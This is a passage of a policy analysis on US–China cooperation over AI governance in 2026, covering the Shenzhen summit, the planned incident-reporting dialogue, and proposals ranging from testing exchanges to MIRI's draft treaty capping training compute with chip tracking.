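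A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. The account suggested an agenda that included a shared definition of major risk, a list of reportable incidents, a deadline for reporting them and consequences for failing to do so. The consequences would be the hardest to agree on. A government that reports an incident admits a failure and may reveal something about its best systems to a rival, so without a duty to report, it has good reasons to keep quiet.

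### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' third summit, in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list either subject.

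On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without importing hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but Bessent said Chinese customers had ordered few as the country tried to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

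The meeting on 19 November was warm despite the restrictions. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, although the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention chips, whereas Xi had complained about American technology restrictions at both Woodside and Lima. China may care less about American chips now that it has more of its own. According to Fudan University, Chinese designs made up over 41% of China's domestic AI chip shipments in 2025. Xi may also have avoided the subject because decisions on tariffs were still to come.

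A day later, Bessent made the main claim about AI, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first rule covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, down to a drone choosing where to fly, while the second covers only major actions and would let AI carry out smaller ones on its own. Later in the interview, Bessent gave a third version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander could comply with that version by approving an operation and then letting autonomous weapons choose their targets.

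Even the narrowest version goes further than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is much weaker. At Lima, both governments published nearly identical wording. The Chinese account of Shenzhen has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should work together against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions.

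The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong, because China's Lima readout also omitted military AI, which its foreign ministry addressed a day later. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. For now, the understanding rests on an American official's description of a private conversation, which is consistent with Xi's general language about human control.

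Reports of a broader deal on guardrails need similar caution. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish such guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The Chinese account does not mention such an agreement. On the same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

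### The missing November round

The dialogue was supposed to meet again by the end of November, and there is no public sign that it did. On 8 October a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the responsible Chinese department (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, 2026). As of 17 November, the two governments had still announced no separate date. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, a caption in the magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November (Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

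Officials may have met privately, and China's Commerce Ministry did not describe the September talks until several days after they took place. The governments might also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. That would be a poor substitute for the technical meeting SIPRI had expected, because the unfinished work consists of details such as reporting deadlines and the definition of an incident.

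As of early December, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have published no rules for when or how to give a warning. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, expected the cuts in import duties and the future of the tariff truce to be left for that meeting.

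## Proposals for joint management of AI, and the objections

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI without settling what the talks should produce, and outsiders have made many proposals. Some want officials to compare testing methods. Others want the two countries to draft rules that everyone else would then be asked to accept, and one group has written an agreement to halt the development of more capable AI. Almost all of these plans follow the logic of the G2, although only one author explicitly argues for a G2.

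### Exchange and warning

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wants the two governments to start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. They could compare ways of organizing "red teams", testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Each side would keep some things secret, including the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models and any specialist biological knowledge developers have fed into them.

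*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by Brookings, proposes regular meetings between technical officials, with no negotiation. The officials would discuss a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would then decide for itself what to adopt. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls this acting in "parallel". It needs no inspectors, because neither side's safeguards depend on the other's, but it cannot restrain a government or company that does not want to adopt safeguards.

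Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and, to a modest degree, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests red lines for AI-enabled hacking, biological risks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander criticize both of these more ambitious ideas, which they think would require trust the two governments do not have.

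They would also keep chip controls, China's open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. This would protect the talks from the dispute that dominated Geneva, but it would leave China with little of what it has asked for. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and then refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. With access off the agenda, Beijing would have to consider the testing methods valuable enough in themselves to take part.

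Asia Society expects it to take at least one to two years to build a layered arrangement in which expert bodies exchange test results and more senior officials supervise them. It suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be easier to discuss than hacking, because American officials are angry about Chinese cyber operations against US infrastructure. Bessent's proposed protocol, by contrast, grew out of worries about hacking.

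### Setting the agenda together

Kissinger and Allison made the best-known case for two-country leadership in "The Path to AI Arms Control" (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2023). They argued that only the United States and China had the talent and computing power to train the most advanced models, which gave the two countries a brief opportunity to agree on limits before the technology spread. Their presidents would begin the discussion, scientists would advise them, and an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency would eventually follow. Bergsten had proposed the same sequence for the world economy.

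Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, has a more elaborate scheme. Friedman's 2025 *New York Times* column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, describes the "trust adjudicator" that the two men would build into every AI product. Before the product acted, this software would check the action against the laws of the country it was operating in, and then against widely shared moral principles such as honesty. Three US–China working groups would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy. Other countries would have to adopt the system to trade with the resulting "zone of trusted AI".

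The evidence that an adjudicator would work is thin. Mundie and some colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables to give it rudimentary moral reasoning, and he thought the small experiment showed promise. Basing an adjudicator on local law is also awkward, since that could require American products in China to enforce Chinese censorship.

Sun, of Tsinghua University, suggests in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities* that China and the United States build on the Lima statement about human control of nuclear weapons by inviting the other nuclear states to help write principles on human control and the risk of escalation. Sun thinks neither government would endorse a formal "G2" but that both would in practice become "joint agenda-setters", much as Bergsten had wanted.

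Zheng Yongnian, who advises Beijing, is the one who uses the name "G2". Wang (2026), in *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace*, reports a July speech in which Zheng said an "institutionalised" G2 could offer a "structural guarantee" of peace. AI was not among the four global problems he listed, so his speech supports the G2 in general rather than any plan for AI.

OpenAI has proposed US-led institutions that China could join, whereas Bergsten had offered China a share of the leadership. In May 2026 OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that follow the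 forum's rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

By September even China's membership was unclear. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more detailed plan that would build on AI safety institutes in ten countries, not including China. National governments would decide whether to put the resulting standards into law. The plan includes a common scale for the severity of AI incidents, which the US–China incident channel lacks.

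### Binding limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement to prevent this. An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would oversee a halt that might last for decades. The central rule limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model:

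| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on the same scale. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed maximum.

Because the two countries do not trust each other, inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it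 in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to these facilities and would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

A rough calculation shows how the chip rule supports the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At half that rate, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small, hidden cluster could therefore easily evade monitoring but could hardly break the ban. Breaking it within a month would take about 770 chips, worth some $24 million. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical partly because frontier development requires thousands of chips, but inspectors would have to find much smaller groups than that.

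Better algorithms would make the task even harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needs 10^24 operations today with only 10^22 operations in about four years, and would not need approval. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a faster rate of about sixfold a year, which would shorten the time to about two and a half years.

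Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Governments would interview researchers, gather intelligence and encourage whistleblowers. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make the job manageable, but their number will matter less as AI systems take over more of the work. The draft depends on both the research ban and a limit on chips, and the research ban is harder to verify.

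Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, make a milder case for a deal, which they thought might appeal to Trump because he likes bargains. They too would probably verify it by tracking computing power. Their model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

Niall Ferguson, who helped coin "Chimerica", now also wants arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and the other between the two superpowers. He proposes that the United States and China use their "duopoly" on advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb. His argument rests on the danger of war, including a Chinese move to control Taiwan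 and its factories, which make nearly all of the most sophisticated chips.

### Do the two countries hold enough of frontier AI?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The combined US and Chinese share of 90% gives the two countries a far stronger claim to lead than the third of world output they had when Bergsten proposed a G2. No one else seems close. Ferguson notes that the best model from Mistral, which he considers Europe's only real AI company, ranked 114th on one leaderboard in mid-2026.

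Washington has good reason to include China, even though the American share is five times the Chinese one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, which limits how long the two could manage by themselves.

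Washington and Beijing have much less control over how AI is used than over how it is trained. Most Chinese models are open-weight, or free to download, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that users can alter such models without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep built-in safeguards in place. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that open models and other outsiders would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Once a company has published a model with that ability, no agreement between the two governments can retrieve the copies.

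The two governments could still restrict the next open model release. China has commercial and diplomatic reasons not to, since open models win it users abroad. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Washington could not easily demand restrictions because its own 2025 AI Action Plan praised the "geostrategic value" of open models.

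### Do their interests overlap?

The two countries' interests overlap most clearly on misuse by non-state actors, since neither gains much from terrorists or criminals having better tools. Chinese institutions take extreme risks more seriously than China's delegation appeared to in Geneva. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers weapons misuse and loss of control, according to Asia Society. Singer adds that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

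Limits on how capable the models may become raise a different concern for China, because they could freeze the race with America ahead. Chinese officials have grounds to suspect this motive. In May 2026 Anthropic, one of the companies most vocal about safety, urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposed halt. Beijing could therefore believe that an agreement would keep China permanently behind, even as Washington worried that it would give up America's advantage.

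Ferguson replies that China should want arms control because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American cyberattack. The Soviet history he recounts makes this doubtful, because the Soviet Union was also vulnerable but would not discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic weapons. He thinks China has more to fear than the Soviet Union did because today's American leaders show less restraint than Truman, but that fear may also make China doubt that they will keep an agreement.

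Altman told *Fortune* in September that a US–China deal was not hard and would be "like a one-page document". The article *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) answered, "If only." One page could state a shared wish to keep dangerous models from terrorists, but MIRI's draft is much longer because most of it deals with what happens if someone cheats.

### Can each government bind its own side?

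Asia Society's main objection is what it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows most about testing frontier models, but it works through voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and officials reportedly told the center in June to pause publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release.

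China has more legal power over its companies than the United States has over its own. Its internet regulator requires developers to register generative AI services and complete security assessments. But no Chinese agency both specializes in frontier risks and has authority over all the bodies involved. The Foreign Ministry can make commitments in a negotiation but cannot give orders to the state planning commission, the police ministry or the army.

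Both governments retain some power despite these weaknesses. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, Washington ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models. Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but, as of mid-July, still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. Washington can evidently bind a company within days when it wants to. But an order issued so suddenly and partly reversed within weeks would do little to reassure a Chinese negotiator.

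Military and intelligence agencies are harder to bind than companies. The US National Security Agency breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, and China's security services have similar interests. Better-staffed AI offices would help test commercial models, but they would not give either side a reason to reveal its hacking tools.

### Would other countries follow?

The best precedent comes from climate policy, which Sun calls an "obvious example" of US–China cooperation with global effects. On 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi jointly announced their countries' climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak by around 2030, and it would get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The two countries produced over a third of the world's greenhouse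 gases. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 had ended in a minimal deal, but thirteen months after the Beijing announcement, nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement.

Obama and Xi's announcement probably helped the Paris Agreement a great deal, because other governments could no longer point to inaction by the two largest emitters. But the United States and China did not design the agreement. Governments had decided in Warsaw in 2013 that each country would propose its own contribution, so countries could join without accepting a target chosen by Washington and Beijing. The European Union had adopted its 2030 target three weeks before the announcement.

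The two governments could copy the method for AI by announcing parallel commitments, such as testing every frontier model for weapons risks before release. Neither would have to trade concessions, and other countries with AI companies could make pledges of their own. Such pledges might also survive a change of government. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, but almost all the other members have stayed.

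A halt to AI development would be much harder to spread this way. Emissions cuts do some good even if one country keeps burning coal, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single developer outside the agreement could make everyone else's restraint useless. Training runs are also easier to hide than emissions, which outsiders can estimate from a country's fuel use. And most countries have no frontier AI to limit, so joining would mainly mean promising never to build any.

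Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence, along with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, to bring most states in. For states that refuse, they propose export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, other means of disrupting their AI work. Bergsten had promised that other countries could negotiate and say no. Under this draft, a state that stayed out could still face enforcement, which comes close to the condominium he denied proposing.

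### The case for third countries

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects to treating AI as a matter for two countries. At Cambridge's Bennett School, he and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and NATO. They found that bodies with very different members had settled on similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection, although they had expected to see the world splitting into camps. ASEAN, for instance, wants authorities to tell citizens when AI affects a decision about them, while the economies in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum rely on officials to approve its use. Turbov argues that the two approaches give people equivalent protection, so countries can cooperate without identical rules.

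He also argues that a two-country arrangement is poorly suited to the threat. If criminals can run capable models on ordinary computers anywhere, police and network defenders everywhere have to be involved. This is a serious objection to relying on the incident channel alone. His evidence for agreement is weaker, because the bodies share many members and copy from one another. As he notes, the G20 endorsed principles first written by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Written priorities also do little to control the few companies that train frontier models.

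Abecassis and colleagues, in a plan published by the Oxford Martin School, propose that other countries build their own frontier model. They argue that middle-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", must otherwise depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind. These countries could pool their computing power, data and researchers, much as European states pooled resources to build Airbus. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who have already left for American laboratories, and the bridge powers would have at most a tenth of the world's computing power between them.

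The Oxford plan and MIRI's are incompatible. A successful third developer would end the duopoly that the two-country proposals depend on, and MIRI's draft would require the coalition to stop that developer. European or Indian leaders who expected Washington and Beijing to agree on such limits would have a reason to build faster.

On 23 November 2026, four days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. He wanted it developed within a year and backed by independent oversight. This alternative would let third countries without frontier companies help write rules whose failure could harm them. But the Trump administration opposes global regulation, and without American consent the framework would not bind the country that controls about three quarters of the computing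 power.
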